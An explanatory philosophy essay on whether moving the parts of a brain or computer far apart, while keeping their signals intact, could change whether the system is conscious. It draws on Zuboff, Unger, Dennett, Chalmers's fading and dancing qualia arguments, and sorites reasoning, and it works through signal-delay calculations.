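# Does the distance between a computation's parts affect whether it is conscious?

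## The question and the ideas it depends on

The parts of a human brain are close together and constantly exchange signals. These two features always occur together in ordinary life, so nobody needs to ask which one matters for having experiences. Philosophers of mind have imagined cases in which one occurs without the other, to find out whether the parts of a conscious system must be close together or only need to communicate.

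Suppose a woman is smelling a rose. Surgeons remove her brain, divide it in half and keep the halves alive in separate nutrient baths, one in a hospital and the other across town. Wherever the cut broke a connection, they fit a radio device. When a neuron in the left half fires an impulse that would have crossed to the right half, the device transmits it to a partner device, which delivers it to the neuron it would have reached in the intact brain, at the same moment it would have arrived. More radio links connect the brain to her body, which is still holding the rose. Each half now receives the same signals as before and does everything it did before. Does anyone still smell the rose?

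Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a piece of philosophical fiction, describes a brain divided in this way. Barnett's *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (2008) describes Peter Unger's 1990 version, in which the pieces stay in live radio contact. The halves do exactly the work they did inside the skull, which is a reason to think the divided brain could smell a rose. But two lumps of tissue in two buildings don't seem like the sort of thing that could.

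### The terms

Consciousness means having experience at all. *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives the usual formula, that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. There is something it is like for a bat to find its way by sonar, even if no human can imagine it, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, uses the same formula and distinguishes consciousness in this sense from "access consciousness", which a system has when information is available to it for reasoning, speech and action. The divided brain is set up to keep access consciousness, since the smell still reaches the neurons that control speech, but it is an open question whether the smell still feels like anything.

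A subject is the thing that has an experience, as opposed to whatever supports or causes the experience. When a tooth aches, the subject is whoever feels the ache, and the heart that supplies her brain with blood only supports her. Barnett relies on this difference in discussing Unger's case. He sees no problem with the idea that widely scattered neurons might support a conscious being, but he finds it odd to suppose that the neurons, taken together, might be a conscious being.

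Functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts and between them and its inputs and outputs. A thermostat and a boiler have a very simple one: the cold closes the thermostat, the closed thermostat switches on the boiler, and the warmth opens the thermostat again. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, spells out what a full specification contains:

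- a number of components;
- a set of possible states for each component;
- rules for how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and for how the outputs depend on those states.

He writes about replacing neurons with silicon chips and does not discuss moving them. But his specification of functional organisation does not include where the components are, so if the radio links work, the woman's brain has the same functional organisation after the operation as before it.

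A realiser is the physical thing that fills a role in such an organisation. Either a strip of bending metal or a microchip can fill the thermostat's role.

Functionalism is the view that a system's functional organisation determines whether it is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of a Martian with silicon states that are caused by injury and that cause anxiety, wincing and a desire for relief. On this view, the Martian is in pain just as a human would be. Chandaria and colleagues compare the mind to a heart, which is a heart if it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. They add that functionalism leaves open how "or even where" functions are realised. Their examples are electronic, hydraulic and chemical, so they are thinking of materials, and extending the claim to distance requires further argument.

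Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the organisation that matters is a computation. On this view, a computer that carries out the same computation as a brain in pain is itself in pain. Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* why a functionalist need not accept this. A computer model of an oven does not cook a turkey, and a functionalist may likewise insist that a state is pain only if it tends to produce real screaming and avoidance. A functionalist may also hold that some causal relations inside the system matter even though they are not computational. Someone who suspects that distance matters in the divided brain could therefore remain a functionalist by finding a causal relation that distance disturbs and arguing that consciousness needs it. This is harder for a computational functionalist, since a description of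 a computation does not normally include how far apart its steps occur.

### Arguments by small steps

Once the radio links are in place, the surgeons can move one half of the brain across town a millimetre at a time. It seems that no single millimetre could make the difference between someone smelling a rose and nobody smelling anything. This is a sorites argument, an old type of argument named after the Greek word for a heap.

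A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. So 999,999 grains make a heap, as do 999,998, and repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), which traces the puzzle to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, points out that the argument works equally well in reverse. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. The two versions contradict each other, which is a good reason not to trust a premise about tiny steps merely because each step looks harmless.

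To put the divided brain in the same form, let C(n) stand for "the system is conscious when its halves are n millimetres further apart than at the start".

1. C(0).
2. For every n, if C(n), then C(n + 1).
3. Therefore C(N), for any number N.

The second line is the tolerance premise that one small added distance never makes the difference between conscious and not conscious. Reaching ten kilometres takes ten million steps of one millimetre. Conversely, if C(0) is true and C(10,000,000) is false, then by ordinary logic there is some n for which C(n) is true and C(n + 1) is false. Anyone who thinks that somebody smells the rose at the start, but that nobody does once the halves are ten kilometres apart, has to address how one added millimetre could make that difference.

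There are four standard ways to respond to an argument of this form.

One response is to accept the conclusion. Nobody wants to do that with sand, because a single grain plainly isn't a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument is a paradox of this kind only if the description is false of the last case in the series. With the divided brain, people disagree about whether the description is false of the last case. So the argument may be a sound argument for a surprising conclusion rather than a paradox.

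Another response is to deny the starting point. In the argument about sand, this means saying that there were never any heaps, which sounds desperate. In the argument about brains, we can deny the starting point and still accept that somebody was conscious, as long as we say that this person was not the collection of neurons.

One can also deny one step. Epistemicists hold that a vague word such as "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, so at some point removing a single grain ends the heap. The equivalent for the brain is an exact distance at which consciousness stops.

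The remaining response is that some of the cases in between are indeterminate, just as it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a man with thinning hair is bald. The tolerance premise is then not wholly true, although nobody can identify a single step at which it is false. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, applies this idea to a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips. He suggests that partway through, it is indeterminate whether the person is having any experience. A faint experience, such as a faint smell of roses, is still definitely an experience, whereas in Mogensen's middle cases there may be no fact about whether the person is having one. The ideas of indeterminate and faint experience can both be applied to distance, though the reasons for believing them may not carry over.

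### Distance, delay and causal connection

Distance, signal delay and causal connection usually change together, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of another. When two people walk away from each other while talking, for example, their voices take longer to arrive, and eventually neither can hear the other. The question about the divided brain concerns only distance, with timing and connection unchanged.

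Radio could plausibly keep the timing fixed when the parts are a few kilometres apart. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so they cross ten kilometres in roughly 33 millionths of a second. Chandaria and colleagues put the relevant activity of neurons on a scale of thousandths to tenths of a second. Unger relies on this difference, as Barnett reports: his radio links are far faster than the signals that cross between neurons, so a device can hold an impulse back until it is due. The scientists in Zuboff's story reject radio because they think even a tiny extra delay at the crossing would put the halves out of step. They are right if a link is slower than the tissue it replaces, but a radio link over a few kilometres need not be.

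However, the halves can be moved only so far apart before signals between them arrive late. A radio signal travels only 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so that is the maximum distance if an impulse originally took that long to cross. To move the halves further apart, the surgeons would have to slow every part of the system, and its inputs, by the same factor. On Chalmers's specification, a uniform slowdown preserves the functional organisation because every state still depends on the same earlier states. Delaying only the signals between the halves can break it, because impulses then meet in the wrong order.

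The two halves of a brain can lose their causal connection without any change in their pattern of firing. Suppose the surgeons record every impulse that crosses between the halves during one sniff of the rose, then cut the link and feed each half its share of the recording at the right moments. During this replay, every neuron fires as it did the first time, but neither half has any effect on the other. If the left half had done something different, the right half would still have fired the same way. Replay therefore destroys part of the functional organisation, whether the halves are ten kilometres apart or side by side on a table. So even if it seems incredible that a replayed brain has experiences, that is not a reason to think distance matters.

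Physical contact is also different, because it ends when the surgeons first cut, before the halves are moved apart. Mills (2020), in *Consciousness and Topology*, discusses Rory Madden's proposal that our ordinary idea of a conscious subject requires it to be topologically integrated, or roughly, in one piece. If consciousness depends on being in one piece, a gap of a hair's breadth could matter as much as a gap of ten kilometres.

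### Why behaviour cannot decide the matter

Asking the woman would not settle this. Suppose a neurologist stands beside her body and asks what she smells. The question reaches her ears, and the radio links carry the signals to the neurons that handle hearing. Each of those neurons gets the input it would have got inside the skull, so it fires as it would have fired there. The same is true of every later neuron, including those that move her tongue. She says, "A rose." If the neurologist asks whether the smell has become fainter since the operation, she answers as she would have with her brain intact.

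Chalmers makes the corresponding point that a man who is part neuron and part chip says all the same things about his experiences as the original man does. Mogensen, discussing the same case, observes that if noticing something is a kind of processing that the functional organisation fixes, the man cannot notice a change either. If so, the woman in the distance case will never be puzzled by a missing smell, whatever has happened to her experience. A recording of each neuron's activity would also come out the same, so instruments could not detect a change in her experience either.

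The scientists in Zuboff's story say that if a mouth were connected to the separated parts, their friend would tell them about the fun he was having. They take this imagined report as confirmation that he is having fun. But every hypothesis about distance predicts that the mouth would produce those words, including the hypothesis that he isn't having any fun, so the report can't favour one hypothesis over another.

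Analytic behaviourists hold that talk of the mind is shorthand for talk of behaviour and dispositions to behave, so a system that acts conscious is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues describe a standard objection, in which Hilary Putnam imagines "super-Spartans" who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves never to show it. Patients with complete locked-in syndrome are a real example of consciousness without outward signs. Nagel describes the opposite case, robots that behave like people but experience nothing. He grants that such robots may be impossible, but denies that anyone could learn this just by analysing the concept of experience.

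So the disagreement has to turn on which answer has the more believable consequences. Chalmers claims no more than this for his own thought experiments, which he offers as arguments for plausibility and not as proof. For a system whose parts move apart while their signals stay the same, there are four answers to compare:

1. Distance makes no difference, and the system remains conscious however far apart its parts are.
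2. Consciousness stops at some exact degree of separation.
3. Consciousness fades as the parts move apart, or it becomes indeterminate whether there is any, with no exact point at which it ends.
4. The collection of parts was never the subject, even when the parts were close together, so moving them apart cannot turn that collection from a conscious thing into an unconscious one.

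## The separation argument, step by step

### Cassander's question

In Zuboff's story, a brain is first separated into parts by accident. It belongs to a wealthy young man with a disease that is rotting all of his body except his nervous system. His scientist friends offer to keep his brain alive in a nutrient bath. They study paid volunteers to learn which patterns of neural firing go with pleasant situations, then use electrodes to produce the same patterns in his brain. One is the pattern he would have had while looking through a hole in a frozen pond. The scientists believe this gives him the experience of seeing the pond, although he has no eyes and there is no pond.

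They all accept what they call the neural theory of experience, which holds that the activity of a man's nervous system determines whether he has an experience and what it is like. They disagree about whether the activity causes the experience or is the experience, but they all think the right activity is enough for the experience to occur.

One night a drunken watchman stumbles, and his arm falls into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. A scientist named Fred thinks the hemispheres would take two months to heal if they were put back together. His colleague Bert suggests running a tiny wire from each disconnected neuron to the neuron it used to reach on the other side, so that impulses would cross as before. The wiring would take less than a week.

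Only a man named Cassander has doubts, and he starts from what the others believe. Normally a man sees a pond only if he has a body and the body is at a pond. The scientists produced the neural activity directly, without meeting either condition, and concluded that neither was necessary for the experience. Now they want to treat the nearness of the two hemispheres as also unnecessary. Cassander asks how they know that it is, since nearness might be a condition of having a whole-brain experience. In that case the wires would reproduce every impulse without reproducing the experience.

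Cassander's objection is fair. If the scientists can produce the pattern of firing while the halves are apart, then the pattern does not require nearness. To conclude that the experience does not require nearness either, they must also assume that the pattern is enough for the experience even when the halves are apart, which is the assumption Cassander questions.

His colleagues answer that the halves could not detect the difference. The parts of the brain responsible for speech and thought would contain no trace of the wires, just as they contain no trace of the bath, so the colleagues don't see how the wires could matter to their friend's pleasures.

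This answer shows only that the young man could not notice or mention the change, and some facts about a person can change without any change in her. A woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies at sea, whatever she is thinking. But widowhood depends on her relation to someone else, and experience doesn't seem to. If Cassander is right to worry, a man's whole experience of a pond could disappear while he went on thinking about the pond and describing it in the same words. That is hard to believe, which is why his colleagues' answer is persuasive. But they give much the same answer later in the story, when the halves no longer affect each other, so the same reasoning might be used to defend almost any change.

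When his colleagues press him, Cassander can only mutter about the disruption of some "experiential field". If such a field existed, weakened with distance, and were necessary for experience, wires that carried only impulses would leave out something experience needs. But the scientists could build a better link that reproduced the field too. The harder question is whether nearness matters once the links carry every influence that each half has on the other.

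Grush (2016), in *Some puzzles concerning relations between minds, brains, and bodies*, imagines links of this better kind and calls the procedure "interfacing". He compares it to a telephone, which adds an intermediary to the causal path from one person's mouth to another's ear. If temperature matters, sensors on one side can control a heater on the other, and if a chemical matters, a detector can trigger its release in the same way. He says interfacing only separates the parts and adds a link to each causal chain. He doubts that either change could remove a mind, since he thinks nearness matters only because it makes causal exchange convenient. The only exception he can think of is a theory that relies on quantum effects such as entanglement, which might not be reproducible at a distance, and he does not take such theories seriously.

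### From a stretched nerve to scattered neurons

Radio links appeared in philosophical fiction before Zuboff's story. In *Where Am I?* (1978), the philosopher Dennett imagines that surgeons remove his brain and keep it in a vat in Houston while his body goes to Tulsa to recover a warhead whose radiation harms brain tissue. For each nerve they cut, the surgeons fit one radio transceiver to the brain and another to the nerve stump in the empty skull.

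The surgeons reassure him that shifting his brain an inch inside his skull would not impair his mind, and tell him to think of the radio links as "a mere stretching of the nerves". They go from an inch to hundreds of miles without considering the distances in between. Still, their reassurance depends on something like the tolerance premise. If an inch is harmless, another inch should be too, and it is hard to see where the harm would begin.

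Dennett asks where he is in the story, and takes for granted that he remains conscious. His brain stays in one piece, which may be why the story is easy to accept. In *The Survival of the Sentient*, Unger (2000) considers a similar case of a sentient being whose brain is in one place and the rest of its body in another. He is inclined to say that the being is a cohesive thing located where its brain is, though he thinks a good defence of this would need complex arguments. If he is right, Dennett's story contains a subject with a distant body rather than a scattered one.

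Unger had already considered a more extreme case in his 1990 book *Identity, Consciousness and Value*. His *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value* (1990) describes the book's account of personal identity as both "psychologically aimed" and "physically based", and argues that other philosophers have greatly underrated physical continuity. The separation case preserves the flow of signals but breaks up the physical thing that carries them.

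As Barnett summarises the case, surgeons remove Unger's brain, divide it into hemispheres and put these in vats several miles from each other and from the body. They fit radio transceivers at the cut surfaces so that communication continues as normal. Then they halve each hemisphere, place the quarters miles apart, and keep dividing until every neuron has its own container and transceiver, miles from any other neuron. The system still controls the body just as it would have from inside the skull.

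Unger finds it incredible that this collection of neurons could itself smell a rose. He assumes that the same neurons were conscious when they were together, so he concludes that a collection of neurons can be conscious only if it is not too widely scattered. Because "too widely" is vague, he also concludes that it can be vague whether something is conscious. Grush writes that he has never heard anyone claim that contiguity matters apart from the causal interactions it allows, but Unger appears to claim this.

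Unger doesn't object to small steps in general. In his 2000 essay he imagines replacing the neurons of a dog named Oscar with inorganic parts over the course of a year, with very little effect on its thought and feeling from one day to the next. He supposes that the finished inorganic brain still supports Oscar's mind, and says he offered a human version of the case in the 1990 book, "perhaps a bit too timidly". This is compatible with what he says about scattered neurons, because Oscar's new brain only has to support a mind, whereas the question about the scattered neurons is whether they are themselves the thing that is conscious.

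### The premises in both directions

The sorites argument about the divided brain left one premise unstated, which is that the surgeons can keep moving the parts outward while every signal still arrives when it should. With that premise added, and with steps of one centimetre, this is the separation argument for any system whose parts already communicate through artificial links:

1. The system is conscious when its parts are in their original places.
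2. If it is conscious when the parts are *n* centimetres further apart than at the start, it is still conscious when they are *n* + 1 centimetres further apart, provided that the signals stay the same.
3. The surgeons can repeat this step, with the signals staying the same, until the parts are many miles apart.
4. Therefore, the system is conscious when its parts are many miles apart.

Someone who shares Unger's reaction to the scattered neurons can run the argument in the other direction:

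1. The system is not conscious when its parts are many miles apart.
2. If it is not conscious when the parts are *n* + 1 centimetres further apart than at the start, it is still not conscious when they are *n* centimetres further apart, provided that the signals stay the same.
3. The surgeons can repeat this step, with the signals staying the same, until the parts are back in their original places.
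4. Therefore, the system is not conscious when its parts are in their original places.

The second premises of these arguments are the same claim in different words, namely that the system is never conscious in one position and not conscious in the next one further out. So by ordinary logic, we can't accept the outward step and reject the inward step. The arguments differ only in which end they start from.

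So three claims cannot all be true: that the compact system is conscious, that the scattered system is not, and that an extra centimetre of separation never makes the difference between being conscious and not. Unger accepts the first two and rejects the third.

The evidence is better for the compact end than for the scattered end. Everyone who reads the argument is conscious and has a compact brain, whereas nobody has ever examined a scattered one. The only reason to think a scattered brain is unconscious is that a conscious one seems absurd. This difference is a reason to prefer the outward argument. But the first premise of that argument goes a little beyond what readers know about themselves, because it concerns a brain that surgeons have already cut up and reconnected. It also assumes that the brain, or its parts taken together, is the thing that is conscious, and a person can be sure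 that she is conscious without being sure of that.

Both arguments also assume that whether a system is conscious depends on its present arrangement, not its history. Some physical states do depend on history. Very pure water can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing if it cools gently, while ice at the same temperature stays ice. If consciousness were like this, a brain might stay conscious as its parts moved apart, while a system built with its parts scattered might never become conscious as they came together. Two systems with their parts in the same positions could then differ in whether they were conscious. This is possible, but it is hard to see why history should matter if the two systems are now doing exactly the same thing.

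### Separating the cuts from the distance

Unger's procedure is a poor test of whether distance matters because each round of halving also doubles the number of pieces. After *k* rounds there are 2 to the power of *k* pieces. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it takes 37 rounds to give every neuron its own container.

| Rounds of halving | Pieces | Neurons in each piece |
| --- | --- | --- |
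| 1 | 2 | 43 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 84 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 82,000 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 80 |
| 37 | 86 billion | 1 |

Suppose somebody thinks that consciousness ends in the twentieth round. It could end because half a million pieces became a million or because the surgeons moved the new pieces miles apart, and Unger's case gives us no way to tell which.

The rounds are also too big for an argument by small steps. The first cuts a brain in half and moves the halves several miles apart. Someone could say that consciousness ends there and still accept that tiny changes never matter.

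Two series of steps avoid both problems. In a cutting series, the surgeons leave everything in place and replace one connection at a time with an artificial link. In a distance series, they only move the existing pieces, a centimetre at a time. For a brain in two halves, a million of these steps put the halves ten kilometres further apart.

Someone can give different answers about the cutting series and the distance series. For example, one brain might be in two pieces ten kilometres apart, and another in 86 billion pieces, each a hair's breadth from its old neighbours. Someone who thinks a conscious thing must be physically continuous should have more doubt that the second brain is conscious, while someone who thinks distance itself matters should have more doubt about the first. If consciousness had already disappeared during the cutting, the distance series could not test whether distance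 affects it.

Nobody could perform these operations. *Minds and Material Composition* places the stories by Zuboff and Dennett in a long tradition of ignoring technological limits, and Grush admits that attaching a trillion tiny transceivers by hand "would be a chore". This doesn't weaken the argument, which is about what would follow if the links worked. The speed of light, however, is a physical limit that better surgery couldn't overcome, so we need to check how far apart the parts can be before their signals arrive late.

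### How much distance a nerve can hide

A nerve signal moving at 10 metres per second takes a millisecond to travel one centimetre, and a radio signal covers 300 kilometres in that time. So if surgeons replace a centimetre of nerve with a radio link, the ends of the link can be up to 300 kilometres apart without making the impulse late. In general, at this nerve speed, a radio link can be 30 million times as long as the stretch of nerve that it replaces. (Real transceivers would use up some of the time themselves, so the true limit would be lower.)

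Within that limit, each centimetre of added distance lengthens the radio signal's journey by about 33 trillionths of a second. The device already delays the impulse, so it can shorten that delay by the same amount, and the neuron at the far end receives the impulse at the same moment as before.

This explains why Zuboff's characters reject radio. They believe that in an intact brain an impulse gets from one hemisphere to the other in practically no time. On that assumption, the link doesn't replace a slow stretch of nerve, so any time the signal spends in the link is extra. A man with little training in physics suggests radio because he thinks radio waves travel instantly, and the others correct him.

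Zuboff's characters are right that radio takes time, but they overlook the time that nerves take. While a signal crosses a ten-kilometre radio link, a nerve impulse moves only a third of a millimetre. To make up for the delay, the surgeons would need to pick up each impulse a third of a millimetre before the cut. Unger, who accepts radio, could be describing the same device as Zuboff's characters, but he disagrees with them about how slow the nerves it replaces were.

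Unger's reasoning works for a few large pieces several miles apart, but it has a problem in the final round, because 86 billion containers need a lot of room. Spread evenly over the Earth's whole surface, oceans included, they would be less than 80 metres apart. To get each neuron even one mile from its nearest neighbours, the surgeons would have to stack the containers in space, in a cube about 7,000 kilometres wide. Radio takes about 24 milliseconds to cross that cube, while a nerve signal at 10 metres per second takes only 15 milliseconds to travel the length of a 15-centimetre brain. So signals across the brain would arrive late unless the original fibres were slower than that. With several miles between neighbours, the delay would be several times worse.

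Dennett makes the opposite mistake and exaggerates the effect of short distances. His narrator can hardly follow a moving object with his eyes when his brain and body are more than a few miles apart. But light travels five miles in about 27 millionths of a second, which is far too short a delay to disturb eye movements. The narrator would have trouble if his body went to the Moon, since each signal would take about 1.3 seconds to get there. Grush gives an example of a three-second delay from brain to body, in which a woman sees a football coming and tries to duck, but the ball hits her in the face before her body responds. He adds that even a delay of a few hundred milliseconds can cause serious problems.

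### When every part has to wait

For greater distances, the argument works better with a computer than with a brain. Neurons can't wait for a late signal, because the effect of one impulse on a neuron fades within a small fraction of a second, but a computer's parts can be built to wait as long as necessary. Switching to a computer weakens the argument's first premise, since many people who are sure that a human brain supports consciousness are not sure that any computer could. Anyone who thinks that no computer could be conscious can reject the argument here without taking a view about distance. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a certain compact computer is conscious.

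Each part of this computer carries out a step, sends its results to the other parts and waits until it has received everything it needs for the next step. The signals take a millisecond to travel, which is nearly all the time that a step takes. If we move the parts about 300,000 kilometres apart, a little less than the distance to the Moon, the signals take a full second. The computer goes through the same steps in the same order, but about 1,000 times more slowly, so activity that used to take one second now takes about 17 minutes. If the parts were a light year apart, it would take about 1,000 years.

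The inputs have to slow down as well. A question that takes three seconds to ask would have to arrive over 50 minutes. If someone asked it at normal speed, most of it would go by between one step and the next, so the computer would not receive the same input.

Unlike uniform slowing of this kind, delaying some signals and not others can change what the brain computes. Suppose a neuron fires only if impulses from two other neurons reach it within a millisecond of each other. One of those neurons is beside it and the other is in the distant half of the brain. If the distant impulse arrives five milliseconds late, the neuron doesn't fire, and neither do the neurons it would have set off. If the brain's experience then changed, the change in computation could explain it, so we wouldn't learn whether distance matters.

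In the computer, some links can be longer than others without causing this problem. A part that needs two inputs waits for both, so the slowest link sets the pace and the results stay the same. Grush calls what stays the same "processing time". He compares it to the timeline of a song whose musicians record their parts on different days. The singer can come in late after the bridge even if she recorded her part years before anyone else, because her lateness is relative to the song. Similarly, a signal in the scattered computer can take an extra second of clock time and still be on time for the step that needs it.

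### Whether slowing could matter

A description of a computation lists the steps and their order but leaves out how long they take, along with a great deal else. An omission is not evidence that the thing omitted is unimportant, so the description doesn't show that speed can't matter to consciousness. Experiences do take time. Someone who already believes that the computation alone determines whether there is consciousness can conclude that speed is irrelevant, but that conclusion depends entirely on the belief.

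A better argument is that the computer cannot detect that it has slowed down. If it judges how long a smell lasted by counting its own steps, it will get the same count as before, and with its inputs slowed too, it will give the same reports about the smell. This argument closely resembles the answer Zuboff's scientists gave Cassander and has the same weakness.

Relativity provides some independent evidence that running 1,000 times slower by somebody else's clock is not enough, by itself, to end consciousness. If a spaceship passed the Earth at very nearly the speed of light, observers on Earth would find that one second on the ship's clocks took 17 minutes on theirs. Nobody thinks the astronaut would lose consciousness as a result.

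The comparison is imperfect, because everything on the spaceship slows down together. The astronaut's brain runs at its normal speed by her own watch, but a technician beside the scattered computer would find it extremely slow by hers. Someone could therefore hold that a conscious system must run at some minimum speed relative to the physical processes around it. This view also faces a sorites argument. We can slow a computer by one part in a million at a time, and consciousness seems no more likely to end at one of those steps than when we move the computer's parts another centimetre apart.

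The compact computer's parts were idle for nearly all of each millisecond, and the scattered computer's parts are idle for nearly all of each second while signals cross space. It may seem that no experience could occur during these waits. But anyone who thinks the compact computer was conscious already accepts that a computer can be conscious despite such gaps, and would need a reason to think that longer gaps are more of a problem.

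Even if slowness matters, we can separate its effect from that of distance. We could keep a second copy of the computer in one room and delay each of its links so that its signals also take a full second to arrive. Both computers would then go through the same steps at the same pace, but only one would have parts that are far apart. If neither is conscious, slowness could be the reason. Distance would explain the lack of consciousness only if the computer in the room were conscious and the scattered one were not.

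## First answer: distance makes no difference

A functionalist can accept the conclusion of the separation argument without relying on small steps. If functional organisation settles whether a system is conscious, and moving the parts doesn't change that organisation, then the scattered system is conscious if the compact one was. The surgeons could move half of the woman's brain across town a millimetre at a time, or drive it there in a van with the radio links running, and on this view neither journey would change anything that consciousness depends on. A functionalist can therefore derive the tolerance premise from a theory instead of relying on a hunch about tiny changes.

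Chalmers's version of the theory, which he calls the principle of organisational invariance, is that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain probably means describing each neuron. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, because otherwise a sleeping man would count as having the same organisation as his waking twin. Chalmers proposes the principle as a law of nature and leaves open whether experience is physical, so a dualist could also give the first answer.

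Anyone who suspects that distance matters, as Cassander does, will reject the principle. Chalmers has two thought experiments that might change their mind. In both, he replaces neurons with silicon chips, so they need some changes before they apply to distance.

### Fading qualia

"Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon system with his own functional organisation, which he calls Robot, would have no qualia. He imagines a series of cases that starts with himself at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, shouting fans and a throbbing head. In each new case a chip takes over the job of one more neuron, until only chips remain and he has become a copy of Robot. His behaviour stays the same throughout. He has rich experience at the start of the series and,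 by hypothesis, none at the end, so his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.

If experience disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron wipes out a whole field of experience, and an experimenter could make that field disappear and return by switching back and forth between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely. He argues that in every fundamental law discovered so far, one quantity depends continuously on another. Even where a small change has a huge effect, a change of intermediate size has an intermediate effect.

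If experience fades, then somebody in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers names Joe, has washed-out experiences. Joe sees a tepid pink where there used to be bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roar, and feels a slight twinge instead of a headache. Yet he talks about the dazzling uniforms and may even complain about the noise. He reasons exactly as well as the man at the start of the series, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, and nothing could ever correct him. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that Joe's experiences never faded, in which case Robot has them too.

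Chalmers denies that this is a sorites argument. He never assumes that one neuron can't make the difference. He allows that consciousness might decline gradually, but objects to what someone halfway through the decline would have to be like. This is useful for the question about distance because the separation argument, unlike his, depends on the tolerance premise.

He was not the first to argue this way. In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) imagines a man called Fred who undergoes a series of operations in which homunculi, or tiny people, take over the work of his neurons. Cuda was arguing against the philosopher John Searle, who had claimed that a device could reproduce the whole formal pattern of a brain's neuron firings and still lack the brain's power to produce mental states.

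The same argument can be applied to distance. Suppose that nobody smells the rose once the halves of the woman's brain are ten kilometres apart. Then her experience of the smell either vanishes at some exact distance or fades as the halves move apart. If it fades, then at five kilometres she perhaps has only a trace of it. Yet when asked, she says that the scent is strong, sweeter than last week's rose and beginning to give her a headache. She is sincere and reasons perfectly well, but she is constantly wrong about her own experience. Anyone who finds this too implausible to accept in Joe's case should also reject it in hers.

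Chalmers comes close to addressing the case of a scattered brain when he extends the argument to systems that differ from a brain in size and shape. A scattered brain is in effect a very large, oddly shaped copy of a compact one.

In one respect the argument is stronger for distance than for chips. Searle could say that chips lack some causal power that neurons have. But the distance series starts with the radio links already in place and keeps every neuron, with whatever powers living tissue has. So someone who believes that only biological brains can be conscious could reject Chalmers's conclusion about silicon and still accept the same conclusion about distance.

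Searle offers another way out, which Chalmers quotes. As chips replace the patient's neurons, he realises with horror that he is going blind. He tries to say so, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. On this description, he knows the truth about his experience but can't express it. Chalmers answers that the system has no room for this new belief. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, and Searle surely isn't attributing the horror to the chips. The answer applies equally to distance. For the woman to think "the smell has gone", some neuron would presumably have to do something it would not otherwise have done, but every neuron does what it would have done anyway.

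### Dancing qualia, and a switch for distance

In the dancing qualia argument, Chalmers supposes that a silicon copy of him would see blue where he sees red. If chips replace his brain a tenth at a time, at least one replacement must change the colour he sees by enough to notice, since ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. He imagines installing a silicon version of that region beside the original, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of his brain. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on his desk changes from red to blue, or back again, in his experience. But the rest of his brain receives the same signals either way, so he never reacts or notices anything odd, even with his full attention on the apple.

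A switch for distance needs two duplicates of a region of the woman's brain, such as one that handles smell. Technicians cut both duplicates into the same pieces and fit both with the same radio links. They keep one duplicate's pieces together in a cabinet and spread the other's across the town, adjusting the delays in the links so that every impulse arrives on time. Both duplicates receive the same inputs, which keeps them in step. The switch connects the rest of her brain to one or the other. Since the cuts and links are alike, the main difference between the switch's two positions is how far apart the pieces are.

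If distance weakens experience, then the woman's experience of the rose's scent grows stronger or weaker each time the technicians flip the switch, once a second. Yet she is concentrating on the scent and would say, if asked, that it is perfectly steady.

The distance version has to scatter one small region of her brain at a time. Switching between her whole brain and a complete scattered duplicate wouldn't work as well because, as Chalmers explains, replacing half of a brain or more may bring in a new person, and it wouldn't be strange for a new person not to notice a change.

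It also works best if she stays conscious throughout. Scattering this one region might end her experience altogether, in which case the switch would produce gaps. Mogensen points out that gaps in consciousness would go unnoticed, because nobody is there to register them. He adds that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps between them. He also reports that Chalmers used to think dancing qualia was the stronger argument but now prefers fading qualia.

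### Could she fail to notice?

Both arguments assume that a rational, attentive person can't be badly wrong about her own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks the dancing argument fails at this assumption. If the signal from the back of the brain to the front is exactly the same before and after the switch, he sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference in experience. By his reasoning, the parts of the woman's brain that judge the smell depend on signals from the region that handles smell. These signals are identical in both positions of the switch, so she would call the scent steady whether or not it was.

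Chalmers could reply that people often notice large changes in what they feel, but in all those cases the brain's functioning changed as well. He himself says that experience and abilities fade together when someone falls asleep, and he treats this as a sign that experience and functioning go together. It also means that all the evidence for his assumption comes from cases where both change. Nobody has ever observed what people notice when experience changes and functioning doesn't.

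There are real patients who are badly mistaken about their experience, such as blind people who insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their powers of reasoning are damaged and Joe's are not. According to Mogensen, Ned Block objected in 2023 that Joe could count as damaged too, because the processes that are supposed to tell him about his experience are failing completely. To insist that Joe is healthy because he has a healthy man's functional organisation is to assume that nothing else matters, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair, though he wouldn't be surprised if somebody repaired the argument, since something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case. (His own way out is to make it indeterminate whether Joe has any experience, which is a form of the third answer.)

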